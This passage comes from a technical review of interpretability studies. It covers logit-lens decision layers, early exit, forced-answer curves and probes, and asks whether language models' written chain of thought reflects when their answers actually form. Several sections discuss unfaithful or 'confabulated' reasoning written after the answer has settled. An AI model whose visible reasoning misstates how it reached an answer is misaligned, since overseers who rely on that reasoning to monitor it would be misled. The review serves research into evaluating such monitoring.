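The layer at which an answer became dominant varied little across the four datasets. It was 25 for Qwen and 20 for Mistral on all four. Llama's was 18 on three datasets and 23 on SuperGPQA, and Granite's was 32 on three and 33 on SuperGPQA. After Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal fine-tuned Qwen and Llama on 8,000 to 10,000 further questions per dataset, Qwen's layer stayed the same and Llama's changed only on SuperGPQA, from 23 to 18, which matched its layer on the other datasets. Giving the two models three or five options instead of four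 did not change the layer.

They conclude that the layer is a property of the architecture, not of training, but the fine-tuning result can't establish that. All the layers in such a model have essentially the same structure before training, so whatever makes layer 25 special in Qwen presumably came from its original training, and a brief fine-tuning would leave it largely intact.

### A choice and its letter

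Qwen answered 86% of the CommonsenseQA questions correctly and 41% of the SuperGPQA questions, yet its decision layer was the same for both. One explanation is that this layer is where the network attaches a letter to its choice, regardless of when it made that choice.

Suppose a multiple-choice question asks which gas plants absorb, and option C is carbon dioxide. The network might first compute "carbon dioxide" and match it to the letter C only in a later layer. The first step might finish by layer 12 on an easy question and by layer 22 on a hard one. If the matching always happens around layer 25, an analyst who looks only at the scores for A, B, C and D will find the same decision layer for both questions and miss the earlier difference.

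The experiments with other labels support this explanation. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal replaced the letters with Arabic or Roman numerals on QASC, a dataset of questions that require combining facts. Qwen's decision layer stayed at 25 each time. With letters, its accuracy was 0.70 after that layer and 0.72 at the end. With Roman numerals, it was 0.57 after that layer and 0.77 at the end. The model could evidently work out the answers just as well, but it needed more layers to turn them into the less familiar labels.

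Some results don't fit this explanation. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal also had Qwen write solutions to mathematical word problems, and took readings at the 10th, 50th, 100th and 200th tokens. Although most words in a written solution are not labels, the top token again stabilised near layer 25, but less sharply. The logit lens may be part of the reason, because it has trouble with the coordinates of earlier layers. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni, 2026) compared it with a trained lens on two models with 32 billion parameters. From the first layer, the trained lens ranked the model's final token top about 20% of the time, whereas the logit lens almost never did so until near the last layer. The trained lens may have predicted the token before the model had computed it, but the comparison still shows that a late,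 sudden appearance under the logit lens may be partly an artefact of the lens.

The result does not always depend on the choice of lens. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) found that the share of correct top predictions in the smallest GPT-2 rose fastest at layers 7 to 9 of 12 under both the logit lens and the tuned lens. Repeating the Hard Decision Layer study with a second lens would show whether its layer 25 result for Qwen also holds.

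In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) provide causal evidence that models handle the form of an answer as a separate step. With a tuned lens, they saw the valid labels rise to the top ranks in roughly the first half of the network, but the order among them kept changing after that. They then patched vectors from a run on a sentiment task, where the answer is "positive" or "negative", into a run on a multiple-choice question. When they patched an early layer of Pythia-6.9B, the model still answered with a letter. When they patched a later one, it answered "positive" or "negative". So by the later layers, the vector determined which set of labels the answer would come from. The test doesn't show when the model chose between A and B.

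Gupta and colleagues also found that the order of the labels can reflect a default. Pythia's middle layers favoured "A", and on the sentiment task "positive" led on average until the last layer. A question whose answer is "A" may therefore have an early first-top layer only because of its letter, which shuffling the options would reveal.

If the network has a sound basis for choosing a letter, that basis must exist by the layer at which the letter becomes dominant. The decision layer therefore gives, at best, the latest depth by which the basis existed, and provides little evidence of how much earlier it arose. It can't by itself measure how much reasoning the network did. It is even less able to show whether written reasoning was necessary, since the models in the main experiments wrote none. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal list this among the study's limitations.

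### Can the model stop there?

If the answer were complete at the decision layer, the model could skip the later layers. Engineers have long pursued this approach, called early exit, to save computation. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal suggest that removing the layers after the Hard Decision Layer could cut Llama by 44% while keeping its accuracy competitive. Their figures make such a cut more plausible for Qwen than for Llama. At that layer, Qwen was within 0.03 of its final accuracy on every dataset, while Llama was 0.14 to 0.17 short on three of the four.

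Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, tested early exit under generous conditions. They let a model stop at any layer whose output scores were similar enough to the final layer's, using similarity values that would not be available in advance in a working system. They then looked for the similarity threshold that skipped the most layers while lowering accuracy by at most five points. Across six models and two benchmarks, the share of layers skipped ranged from zero to 7.3%. On a multiple-choice benchmark, Llama 2 7B could skip 4.7% and its successor, Llama 3 8B, only 0.2%. The highest figure came from the newer GPT-OSS-20B, so the decline across generations is not uniform.

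These results contradict the Hard Decision Layer less than they seem to. Wei and colleagues required a close match across the whole vocabulary at every token the model wrote, and an early mistake could corrupt everything after it. The four answer letters can reach their final ranking long before the rest of the vocabulary does. The method also doesn't set a strict upper limit on early exit, because it chose layers by similarity rather than by whether exiting there would preserve the answer. But it does show that when the correct token leads at a middle layer, much of the computation still remains.

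Intervening on the layers gives similar results. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) skipped individual layers, mainly in Llama 3.1 70B. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model had little effect on the computation at later tokens, but it affected the prediction of the next token about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. The later layers seem to refine the current prediction without producing intermediate results that the model uses at later tokens.

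### Depth, difficulty and effort

Depth may respond to difficulty in ways the Hard Decision Layer is too coarse to show. The study gives one layer per dataset, taken from an averaged curve, so it would miss differences between individual questions. In *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025) applied the stays-top rule to each question separately, using a tuned lens on five models and 11 multiple-choice datasets. Right and wrong answers became final at broadly similar layers, though wrong answers tended to do so slightly later. In their results table, 81 of the 85 correlations are positive, although none reaches 0.5. (The text of the paper puts the positive share at 97%.) If errors are a rough sign of difficulty, these results suggest that depth responds to difficulty, but weakly.

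Depth varies much more with the kind of token. Gupta and colleagues found that words such as "the" first became the top prediction around layer 5 of 32 in Pythia-6.9B, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so closer to layer 20. When the answer to a factual question was three tokens long, its first, second and third tokens first became the top prediction at about layers 27, 20 and 12. Later tokens are easier to predict once the earlier ones are written, as "York" is after "New". Common words lead early partly because early layers rank frequent tokens highly whatever the context, and later layers replace most of these predictions. But Gupta and colleagues found the same broad pattern when they counted the last time a token crossed a given rank instead of the first.

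Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, make the strongest case for treating depth as a measure of effort. For every token in a solution, they compare the logit-lens prediction at each layer with the final one, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of the difference between two distributions. A token settles at the first layer where the divergence is 0.5 or less, and it counts as "deep-thinking" if it settles in roughly the last 15% of the layers. The share of deep-thinking tokens had an average correlation of 0.687 with accuracy across 32 combinations of model and benchmark, while the total number of tokens had a correlation of −0.594, so longer solutions were usually less accurate.

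This rule can count a prediction as settled while it is still changing. Chen and colleagues use the lowest divergence reached so far, intending a strict test, but this running minimum passes the threshold at the same layer as the divergence itself first does. In the eight-layer example, treating all other tokens as one, the divergence is 0.36 at layer 3, rises to 0.52 at layer 4 and falls to 0.28 at layer 5. Under the rule, the prediction settles at layer 3, just before the rival overtakes it.

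The correlation is also weaker evidence than its size suggests. Chen and colleagues sorted the solutions into five groups by their share of deep-thinking tokens and correlated the group averages, which removes most of the variation between solutions. The groups also mix different questions. Another experiment avoids both problems by comparing solutions to the same question. The model wrote 48 solutions to each question, and Chen and colleagues took a majority vote among the half with the highest shares. This matched or beat a vote among all 48 in every comparison they report, so the measure carries some information about quality. But they computed the shares from only the first 50 tokens, which can contain little of the solution. The measure may reflect a promising start more than the effort that produced the answer.

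Two other studies found no sign that harder problems use more depth. Csordás and colleagues computed a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect $e_\ell$ on later tokens:

$$d = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell\, e_\ell}{\sum_\ell e_\ell}$$

The score stayed flat as mathematics problems became harder and as factual questions required more steps, with 20 examples at each level. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) compared Qwen2.5 models with versions trained to write long chains of thought, on three benchmarks of increasing difficulty, and found no consistent difference in depth between the models or between the benchmarks.

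Their results also depend heavily on how depth is defined. For the 14-billion-parameter base model on grade-school mathematics, three definitions gave layers 30, 40 and 45 of 48. The version trained for long reasoning gave 30, 39 and 44. Changing the definition moved the result by up to 15 layers, while changing the model moved it by at most one. In the smallest long-reasoning model, one of the lens-based definitions gave layer 20 on the easiest benchmark, layer 1 on the next and layer 24 on the hardest. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that these measures are unstable.

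A model may reason a great deal even if its answers become dominant at about the same layer on easy and hard problems, because it can use more forward passes on a hard problem by writing more. Csordás and colleagues describe chain of thought as moving the combination of intermediate results out of the network and into the text. If they are right, a model that relies heavily on its written steps should have a constant decision layer.

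### With and without written reasoning

None of these experiments isolates how the written reasoning affects the layer at which an answer becomes dominant. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal's main experiments allowed no reasoning. Hu and colleagues compared models with different weights, so any difference could have come from the training. A fair comparison would give one model the same question twice, with the options in the same order, and have it answer once immediately and once after its own chain of thought. Both prompts would end with the same phrase, such as the open bracket that calls for a letter. The analyst would read the vector at the last token of that phrase, which has the same role in both runs despite its different position in the sequence. Reading the vector at the end of the question would not work for both runs, because in the second run the late layers at that point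 are computing the first word of the reasoning.

With one lens and one rule, both fixed beforehand, each question $i$ then gives a difference in depth:

$$\Delta_i = \ell_i^{\text{written}} - \ell_i^{\text{direct}}$$

A negative difference means that the answer became dominant at an earlier layer after the model had reasoned in writing. The written steps may have already done some of the computation, but the model may also be copying the answer, since a chain of thought often ends by stating it and copying is easier than working it out. In one solution shown by Chen and colleagues, the answer "13" became readable at earlier layers after the model had written it once. The comparison therefore needs a third run, in which the analyst deletes any statement of the answer from the reasoning but keeps the steps that led to it.

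A difference of zero between the decision layers is even easier to misread. If Qwen answers B when asked directly and C after reasoning, and both letters become dominant at layer 25, the decision layer is the same even though the reasoning text changed the answer. The model may look up the letter at a fixed depth whether the choice came from the question alone or from a long derivation. The analyst should therefore record which answer becomes dominant as well as the layer, and track both B and C through the layers of both runs.

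Some of the questions also need to be ones the model can't answer without reasoning first. On easy questions, the two runs may agree because the reasoning was unnecessary, and then their depths provide no evidence about cases where it matters. Even on hard questions, the comparison shows only how the text changes the computation at the final position. To find when the answer became available during the reasoning, the analyst has to take readings at several points in the text, as Li and colleagues do.

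## When the answer forms relative to the written steps

An analyst can track a model's answer through its reasoning without looking inside the network, by cutting the text off after each step and making the model answer immediately. This shows the earliest step at which the model would have given its eventual answer. Readings of intermediate layers aim to find the same point without interrupting the model, so these forced answers are a natural benchmark for them.

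### Forced answers

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, ran the test on a model with 175 billion parameters and eight multiple-choice datasets. They sampled 100 chains of thought per question, which averaged only four sentences each. They cut each one after every sentence, asked for the single most likely answer, and recorded how often it matched the answer the model gave after the full text. If $m(x)$ is the share of matches when the model has seen a fraction $x$ of its reasoning, their summary score is the area over that curve:

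$$\mathrm{AOC} = 1 - \int_0^1 m(x)\,dx$$

A score of zero means the model would have given its final answer at every point, even before the first sentence. AQuA's algebra problems scored 0.44 and LogiQA's logic puzzles scored 0.26, while the other six datasets scored between 0.02 and 0.12. The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA and less than 10% on the three lowest-scoring datasets.

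These scores were only weakly related to how much the reasoning improved accuracy. LogiQA had the second-highest score, but reasoning raised accuracy on it by only one percentage point, so the text must have made about as many correct answers wrong as it fixed. Lanham and colleagues also caution that reasoning can be faithful even when it is written after the conclusion is settled, and that reasoning which changes the answer can still be unfaithful.

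### Tracing the probability of an answer

Counting matches misses any change in confidence that leaves the top answer in place. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Probe*, therefore tracked the model's confidence through the reasoning, and found that the reasoning seemed unnecessary for many questions, especially simple ones. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, applied the method to eight models. After each step $r_i$ they added a request for an answer and recorded the probability of the answer $A_f$ that the model eventually gave, relative to the other options:

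$$c_i = P(A_f \mid \text{question}, r_1, \ldots, r_i)$$

Ordinary instruction-tuned models changed their initial answer in 25% of cases, and models trained to reason by reinforcement learning did so in 24%. Distilled models, which learn by imitating a stronger model's written reasoning, changed theirs in 65%. The distilled models' curves often rose sharply at the last step, while the instruction-tuned models' curves were mostly flat except on hard questions. Lewis-Lim and colleagues don't regard a flat curve as proof of unfaithfulness, since a model may accurately describe reasoning that no longer affects its answer.

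The 65% partly reflects how badly distilled models answer without reasoning first. On the five-option questions of CommonsenseQA, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B got 19% right before reasoning, which is no better than guessing. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model of the same family and size, got 87%. The distilled model probably encodes many of the same everyday facts, but its training gave it little practice at answering immediately. A forced answer shows the model's output at that point, which can leave out some of what the network has already computed.

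Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, tested successive training stages of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on 100 addition problems with two or four digits. Two of the versions answered correctly 98% and 99% of the time with no written reasoning. When given two-thirds of a written solution and then asked for the answer, they were right only 17% to 22% of the time. With the complete solution, they were right 89% to 96% of the time. A solution cut off partway may end in a column sum or a carried digit, which can draw the model towards an intermediate number, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that the network had lost the answer.

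Dalton therefore separates being able to answer now from having a stable answer. If $A_j = 1$ when the forced answer at point $j$ is correct, the answer is stable from

$$k^{*} = \min\{k : A_j = 1 \text{ for every } j \ge k\}$$

This point is the equivalent, in the written text, of the stays-top layer. On four- and six-digit problems, at most 18.8% of the solutions in any condition had passed it by halfway. In contrast, *Settle* (2026) reports that on the competition problems of MATH-500, 84% to 88% of the solutions from three models reached a stable correct answer early, typically between 19% and 32% of the way through. Some of the difference may be because a model writing out column addition has few chances to state the total before the end, whereas a long solution to a competition problem often includes a lot of checking.

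Both of these studies track the correct answer, whereas *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) tracks whichever answer the model finally gives, right or wrong. It marks commitment at the sentence that brings the largest rise in confidence, which is the steepest-gain rule applied to position. In gpt-oss-20b the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so the commitment point was usually clear. It fell 43% to 68% of the way through that model's reasoning, depending on the benchmark, but only 13% to 23% of the way through Gemma 4's. These figures leave out questions that the model could answer correctly without reasoning, where commitment would presumably come earlier.

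Scalena and colleagues acknowledge that asking the model for an answer is itself an intervention, because it makes the model commit to an answer when it might have continued reasoning. Reading the intermediate layers instead could avoid this, provided that it detects the same thing as asking does.

### Comparing the lens with the text

Li and colleagues take such readings at every step, using the logit lens. Their program splits the reasoning at line breaks, sentence endings and words such as "therefore". At the end of each step, they apply the lens to every second layer and check the probability of the correct answer's token. If that probability exceeds 0.3, they count the model as internally committed to the answer at that step. They count the written reasoning as having reached the answer once the correct answer or a normalised variant has appeared anywhere in it so far.

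Write $b_t = 1$ if the internal reading is above the threshold at step $t$, and $w_t = 1$ if the answer has appeared in the text by then. Otherwise each is 0. For a text of $T$ steps, Belief-CoT Agreement is the share of steps at which the two match:

$$\mathrm{BCA} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}[\,b_t = w_t\,]$$

The Convergence Timing Gap is $t_w - t_b$, the number of steps from when the internal reading first crosses the threshold ($t_b$) to when the answer first appears in the text ($t_w$).

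Suppose a solution has 12 steps, the model writes the answer only at step 12, and the internal reading is above the threshold from step 4 on. The reading and the text agree at steps 1 to 3, where neither has the answer, and at step 12, where both do. At steps 4 to 11, only the reading has it. The agreement is therefore 4/12, or about 0.33, and the gap is 12 − 4 = 8 steps.

Li and colleagues write the probability as depending on both layer and step, but their definition of agreement applies a threshold without specifying which layer they use or how they combine several. In their models the probability often rises sharply near the last layers, so this choice could matter a great deal.

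### Results across nine models

The nine models had 7 to 32 billion parameters. Averaged over all of them and seven benchmarks, agreement was 61.9%. It varied widely between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Task | Mean agreement | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProsQA | Finding a path through a graph | 0.27 | 0.04–0.37 |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic knowledge | 0.52 | 0.13–0.92 |
| MATH-500 | Competition mathematics | 0.61 | 0.53–0.74 |
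| PrOntoQA | Logical deduction | 0.68 | 0.50–0.91 |
| BBH Logical Deduction | Working out the order of objects | 0.72 | 0.49–0.87 |
| BBH Tracking Shuffled Objects | Following a series of swaps | 0.75 | 0.51–0.90 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 0.78 | 0.70–0.81 |

Six of the models form three pairs, each pairing a Qwen2.5 model with a version of the same size distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Distillation changed mean agreement by −0.005 at 7 billion parameters, +0.056 at 14 billion and −0.106 at 32 billion. The drop at 32 billion comes almost entirely from MMLU-Pro, where agreement fell from 0.897 to 0.231. Without that benchmark, the drop is only 0.012, so these results don't show that training a model to reason makes its text a better or worse guide to when its answer forms.

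Distillation changed the kinds of mismatch more than their overall frequency. In the largest pair, the share of "confabulated" mismatches, in which the reading does not change, fell from 57.6% to 37.4%. The share of "contradictory" mismatches, in which the reading and the text disagree with high confidence, rose from 7.1% to 28.9%.

Li and colleagues also measured how much the written reasoning improved accuracy for five models. Agreement tended to be lower where reasoning helped more, with a correlation of −0.42 across 35 combinations of model and benchmark. Without one benchmark, ProsQA, the correlation is +0.09, indistinguishable from zero. The models got almost nothing right on ProsQA without reasoning and more than 94% right with it. Li and colleagues consider ProsQA the clearest case of a general trade-off between useful reasoning and reasoning that reveals when the answer formed. Because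 only ProsQA supports this trade-off, it is better treated as specific to that benchmark.

In one ProsQA solution by the distilled 32-billion-parameter model, the lens gave the correct answer a probability above 0.8 from the first step, and the model then wrote more than 30 further steps. This early result is puzzling because models fail nearly all of these questions when they have to answer directly. The lens may have been tracking a piece of a word. ProsQA uses invented names such as "wumpus", and in one example the answer token appears to have been the fragment "ump", which many of these names share. A high probability for "ump" would show only that the model was about to write one of these names.

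### What a stuck reading would score

A high agreement score need not mean that the text keeps pace with the network. Take the same 12-step solution, with the answer written at step 12, and suppose that the lens doesn't work on this model and never crosses the threshold. It then agrees with the text at steps 1 to 11 and scores 11/12, far better than the working lens did. A reading that is always above the threshold agrees only at step 12 and scores 1/12. In general, these two stuck readings score

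$$\frac{t_w - 1}{T} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{T - t_w + 1}{T}$$

which always add up to 1. Both depend only on when the answer appears in the text.

This might explain the odd results on MMLU-Pro, where four models scored between 0.895 and 0.916 and the other five between 0.128 and 0.254. The split does not follow size or family, since Qwen2.5 is in the upper group at 7 and 32 billion parameters and in the lower group at 14 billion. If the answer string usually appears near the end of the text, models whose readings are stuck below the threshold would score in the upper group, and models whose readings are stuck above it would score in the lower group. The groups would be reversed if the string usually appears near the beginning. Readings stuck below the threshold in all nine models could also produce both groups, if some models mention the answer early and others late.

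This explanation is calculated from the definition. Li and colleagues do not report it, and confirming it would take the step-by-step readings. Some details in the paper fit it. In the distilled 32-billion-parameter model, which is in the lower cluster, the correct answer's probability on MMLU-Pro was lower at the last layer than at the first, which suggests that the reading stayed below the threshold. The paper also reports negative timing gaps on this benchmark, meaning the answer string appeared in the text before the reading crossed the threshold.

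Li and colleagues found that moving the threshold anywhere between 0.1 and 0.5 changed mean agreement by less than 0.003. They take this as a sign of robustness, but a reading stuck near zero or near one would be just as insensitive to the threshold. Reporting what both stuck readings score on the same texts would be more informative. Without those baselines, it is hard to say whether 61.9% is low. If answers typically appeared about 60% of the way through the text, a lens that detected nothing would score about the same.

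Agreement also does not seem to measure early commitment. Li and colleagues calculated how often the reading had crossed the threshold by the middle of the text, and found that this rate had almost no correlation with agreement (0.05). They conclude that agreement captures something that simpler measures miss. But the weak correlation also means that a low agreement score alone can't support the claim that a model settled on its answer early.

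### Whose answer, and where it appears

The lens is used to detect the correct answer, whereas Lanham, Lewis-Lim and Scalena use forced answering to detect the model's own answer. This difference matters whenever the model is wrong. If the correct answer is 30 but a model settles on 32 at step 2 and writes 32 at step 12, the correct answer may never appear in either the lens readout or the text. The model would then get a perfect agreement score, even though its reasoning continued for ten steps after it had settled. In a separate experiment on 40 GPQA questions, Llama 3.1 8B initially got none right, yet its agreement on that benchmark is 0.779. Much of that agreement probably comes from steps at which neither the lens nor the text had the correct answer. Tracking the model's own final answer instead of the correct one would fix this.

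The text side of the comparison has a different problem, because an answer string can appear for reasons unrelated to the conclusion. In the triangle problem, the perimeter is 30 cm and the area is 30 square centimetres. A model that works out the area first would count as having reached the perimeter, at that step and every later one, because the measure looks at all the text so far. This is especially likely in multiple-choice questions, where a model may mention every option before choosing one. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a safer method, in which a language model judges whether each sentence commits to an answer or is only an intermediate step.

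A logit lens reading at the end of a step largely shows whether the model is about to write the answer, because the lens predicts the next token and Li and colleagues do not mention asking the model for an answer at that point. In one of their examples, Qwen2.5-14B used the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to show that an expression is at least 16. The lens gave the answer a probability of 0.00 at that step and 1.00 at the next, where the model wrote that the minimum is 16. They acknowledge that the lens may be detecting commitment to a token here rather than knowledge of the solution. Trained probes can have a similar problem. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) found settings where the probes tracked the candidate about to be written far better than the final answer.

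### Steps written after commitment

Li and colleagues classify 58.0% of the 168,302 mismatches between the reading and the text as "confabulated", which they describe as text that continues after the internal answer has stabilised. Their criterion is weaker than this description. It requires only that the reading and the text disagree at a step and that the answer's probability has changed by less than 0.02 between neighbouring steps. The probability need not be high. If the text has already stated the answer and the lens probability stays at 0.01 throughout, every later step counts as confabulated.

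This seems to have happened with Gemma 3 27B, which compresses its output scores. All 5,880 of its mismatches count as confabulated, and the reading did not lead the text by two or more steps in any of its solutions. A reading that never crosses the threshold would produce the same results. Li and colleagues note the compression and show that excluding this model lowers the overall share only to 56.5%.

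The problem may extend to other models. About 85% of the confabulated events come from solutions in which the reading did not lead the text by two or more steps. Li and colleagues use this figure to argue that confabulation is more than a by-product of early commitment. But if the lead is one step at most, then at most one step can lie between the internal answer and the written one. The other events in those solutions must be steps at which the text had the answer and the lens did not, or must come from solutions that never state the correct answer in a recognisable form. (One of the paper's examples uses a threshold of 0.8 to measure the lead, which would leave room for some exceptions.)

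A smaller sample gives better evidence of commitment. Across 1,704 confabulated steps from 314 solutions, the correct answer had an average probability of 0.851, so in these steps the lens was detecting that answer. However, the sample covers less than 2% of all such events. Li and colleagues stress that the committed answer never changed during these steps, and argue that real checking would sometimes have changed it. But the selection criterion excluded steps where the probability moved much, and a check that confirmed the answer wouldn't move the probability.

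Li and colleagues also asked three language models to classify 300 cases using the text and some summary signals. The majority label matched the automatic label only 24% of the time. They take the disagreement as evidence that the text hides what is happening inside the model that wrote it. It could also mean that the automatic labels are wrong, and part of the disagreement arises because the three models labelled whole solutions while the automatic detectors labelled steps.

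### The paper's checks on the lens

Li and colleagues compared the logit lens with two other ways of reading intermediate layers. It matched Patchscopes on about 75% of 8,864 steps. At middle layers, every mismatch was a case where Patchscopes found the answer and the logit lens did not. They conclude that the logit lens is conservative and that the agreement scores are therefore lower bounds. The first conclusion is plausible, although Patchscopes may have carried the computation further than the original run had. The second doesn't follow, because missing an answer before the text states it raises the agreement score, as the 11/12 in the worked example shows.

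A tuned lens and the logit lens gave the same result on at least 99.2% of steps in four combinations of model and benchmark. This rules out a large difference between the lenses there, but they would also agree almost perfectly if both readings stayed below the threshold. None of the four included MMLU-Pro.

To test whether the answer's direction has any causal role, they ablated it from the vector at the final token and had the model generate a new response. Besides ordinary ablation, they tried subtracting 3, 5 and 10 times the vector's component along the direction, and reported whichever strength changed the answer's probability most. The effect was largest in the distilled 32-billion-parameter model on ProsQA, where 11 of 20 answers (55%) switched between right and wrong. On GPQA the effect never exceeded 10%.

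At a strength of 10, the procedure reverses the direction and makes it nine times as large, rather than removing it. Some outputs were strings of repeated fragments, so part of the 55% reflects a model that had stopped working. The paper reports no comparison with random directions of the same strength, which would show how much of the effect is specific to the answer. Even a specific effect would show only that the direction matters for producing the answer, which is expected of the answer's own unembedding direction under almost any account of the network.

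The remaining checks intervene on the text and test more directly whether the answer depends on the confabulated steps. In the first, Li and colleagues took 2,088 solutions in which only the confabulation detector fired clearly. They cut each solution at the confabulated step where the correct answer had its highest probability, then forced the model to answer. Accuracy was 0.078 higher than after a cut at a random step. They argue that this would not happen if the answer depended on the confabulated steps.

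The comparison favours that result because it sets the point where the lens read the correct answer most strongly against a randomly chosen point. Against a cut one or two steps away, the advantage falls to 0.028. It was between 0.045 and 0.103 on four benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro and ProsQA, but about zero on MATH-500 and GPQA. The test does support the lens itself, since the model is somewhat more likely to give the correct answer when forced to answer where the lens reads it most strongly. Testing whether the rest of the text was unnecessary would require comparing the cut with the complete solution.

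The donor test avoids most of these difficulties because it leaves the rest of the reasoning in place. In 1,733 solutions, Li and colleagues replaced a confabulated step with text of the same length from a confabulated step in another solution, then forced the model to answer. Accuracy changed by −0.002, which is indistinguishable from no change. The same replacement lowered accuracy by 0.020 at a neighbouring step and by 0.021 at a random step. The model evidently did not need the words of the confabulated step to produce the answer.

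Replacing a random step with irrelevant text lowered accuracy by only about two points, so the model could do without most single steps in these solutions, whatever their label. Later steps may repeat what the replaced one contained, and a test that replaces one step at a time can't detect steps that matter only in combination. On PrOntoQA, however, replacing a confabulated step lowered accuracy by 0.088. The deductions in that task depend closely on one another, and the model was still using some of the steps that the measure had classed as written after the fact.

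## Answers that can be decoded before the reasoning is written

A logit lens predicts the next token, so it is poorly suited to finding an answer that the model won't write for another thousand tokens. With enough questions and the model's final answer to each, an analyst can instead train a probe to predict the final answer from the vectors at the end of the prompt, before the reasoning begins. Researchers who tried this could decode the answer on some tasks but found little or nothing on others. The answer can usually be decoded when one pass through the network could produce it, and much less often when each step depends on the last.

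### Fitting a probe to the final answer

Cox and colleagues used one of the simplest kinds of probe. They gave yes-or-no questions to five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters and recorded the residual-stream vector at the colon of "Let's think step by step:", the last token before the reasoning. The models then reasoned and answered. For each layer, Cox and colleagues averaged the vectors from questions that ended in "yes" and from those that ended in "no", and used the difference as the probe's direction:

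$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}$$

To score a new question, they measured how closely its vector $h$ points along $w$:

$$s = \cos(h, w) = \frac{h \cdot w}{\|h\|\,\|w\|}$$

Each probe learned from 500 questions and faced 500 new ones. The measure of success was the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" question scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" question:

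$$\mathrm{AUC} = P(s_{\text{yes}} > s_{\text{no}})$$

Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose two "yes" questions score 0.4 and 0.1, and two "no" questions score 0.2 and −0.3. The "yes" question scores higher in three of the four yes–no pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. AUC needs no cut-off between "yes" and "no", so it does not give the share of answers that a probe with a cut-off would predict correctly.

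A lens uses the model's own unembedding to translate a vector into words. A probe instead learns its direction from labels, so it can find an answer that no direction in the vocabulary expresses. In Gemma 2 2B, the probe for anachronisms had an AUC of 0.997, but when Cox and colleagues applied the unembedding to its direction, the top words included "severe", "heavy" and "fortawesome". Other directions gave more sensible words, such as "impossible". They suggest that the probes detect general concepts like implausibility, from which the answer follows, rather than a stored "my answer is A". They had shuffled the options and labelled each answer by its meaning, so a probe that detected only the letter would have failed.

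Some methods fall between a lens and a probe. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, trained a small network for each layer to predict the final answer, but kept the model's unembedding for the last step:

$$\mathrm{TeleLens}(h) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,B\,\mathrm{GeLU}(A h)\big)$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are trained matrices, and GeLU is a simple non-linear function. The best readings came from layers between the middle and the end of the network, around layer 48 of 64 in Qwen3-32B and layer 21 of 28 in a smaller model. The last layers probably give worse readings because they are preparing the next token.

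Probe results are also easier to misread because a probe can be fitted to its target. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) points out that a linear probe tests whether information is present, not whether the model uses it. Low accuracy doesn't show that the information is absent, since it may be in a form that a linear map can't extract. A probe, like the tuned lens, may also compute part of the answer itself from what the vector contains.

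### Questions that one pass can answer

Cox and colleagues used four tasks: spotting anachronisms, judging whether an action is socially acceptable, judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible, and checking a claim about the order of several objects. Averaged over the five models, the results were:

| Task | AUC before reasoning | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
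| Anachronisms | 0.996 | 78.4% | 79.6% |
| Social judgement | 0.996 | 85.8% | 85.6% |
| Sports plausibility | 0.910 | 72.2% | 81.5% |
| Logical deduction | 0.748 | 68.6% | 78.2% |

The AUC exceeded 0.9 in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Cox and colleagues attribute the differences to how useful the reasoning is, but usefulness alone doesn't account for them. Reasoning raised accuracy by nearly the same amount on sports as on logical deduction, yet the sports answers were much easier to predict. A sports question mostly requires recalling what someone plays, while logical deduction requires combining several premises.

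The probes predicted the models' own answers, including the wrong ones. After reasoning, Qwen 2.5 1.5B got 67.2% of the anachronism questions right, but the probe predicted its answers with an AUC of 0.988. A probe that detected only whether a statement contained an anachronism would have scored far lower, because it would have mispredicted the model's answer on most of the questions the model got wrong.

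Even so, a model can't always give an answer immediately, even when a probe can predict it. On the sports questions, a probe predicted Gemma 2 9B's answers with an AUC of 0.956, but when Cox and colleagues replaced the model's reasoning with an ellipsis and asked for the answer, 52% of a sample of correct answers changed. This was the most extreme case, and the strange format may have confused the model.

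Reasoning models can also settle some choices early. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied tool calls, in which a model uses an outside program such as a weather service. Two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, received a request and a list of tools, and could call a tool or do something else, such as ask for more information. Before the first token of reasoning, a probe predicted whether the model would call a tool, with an AUC above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and benchmark and above 0.90 in the fourth. This early prediction matched the probe's prediction at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time.

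The prompts may explain part of this success. Some listed no tools, and one benchmark took its solvable and unsolvable requests from different collections, so a probe could have relied on differences in style. Comparing the probe with a classifier given only the prompt text would show how much the model's own processing adds.

### Following an answer through the text

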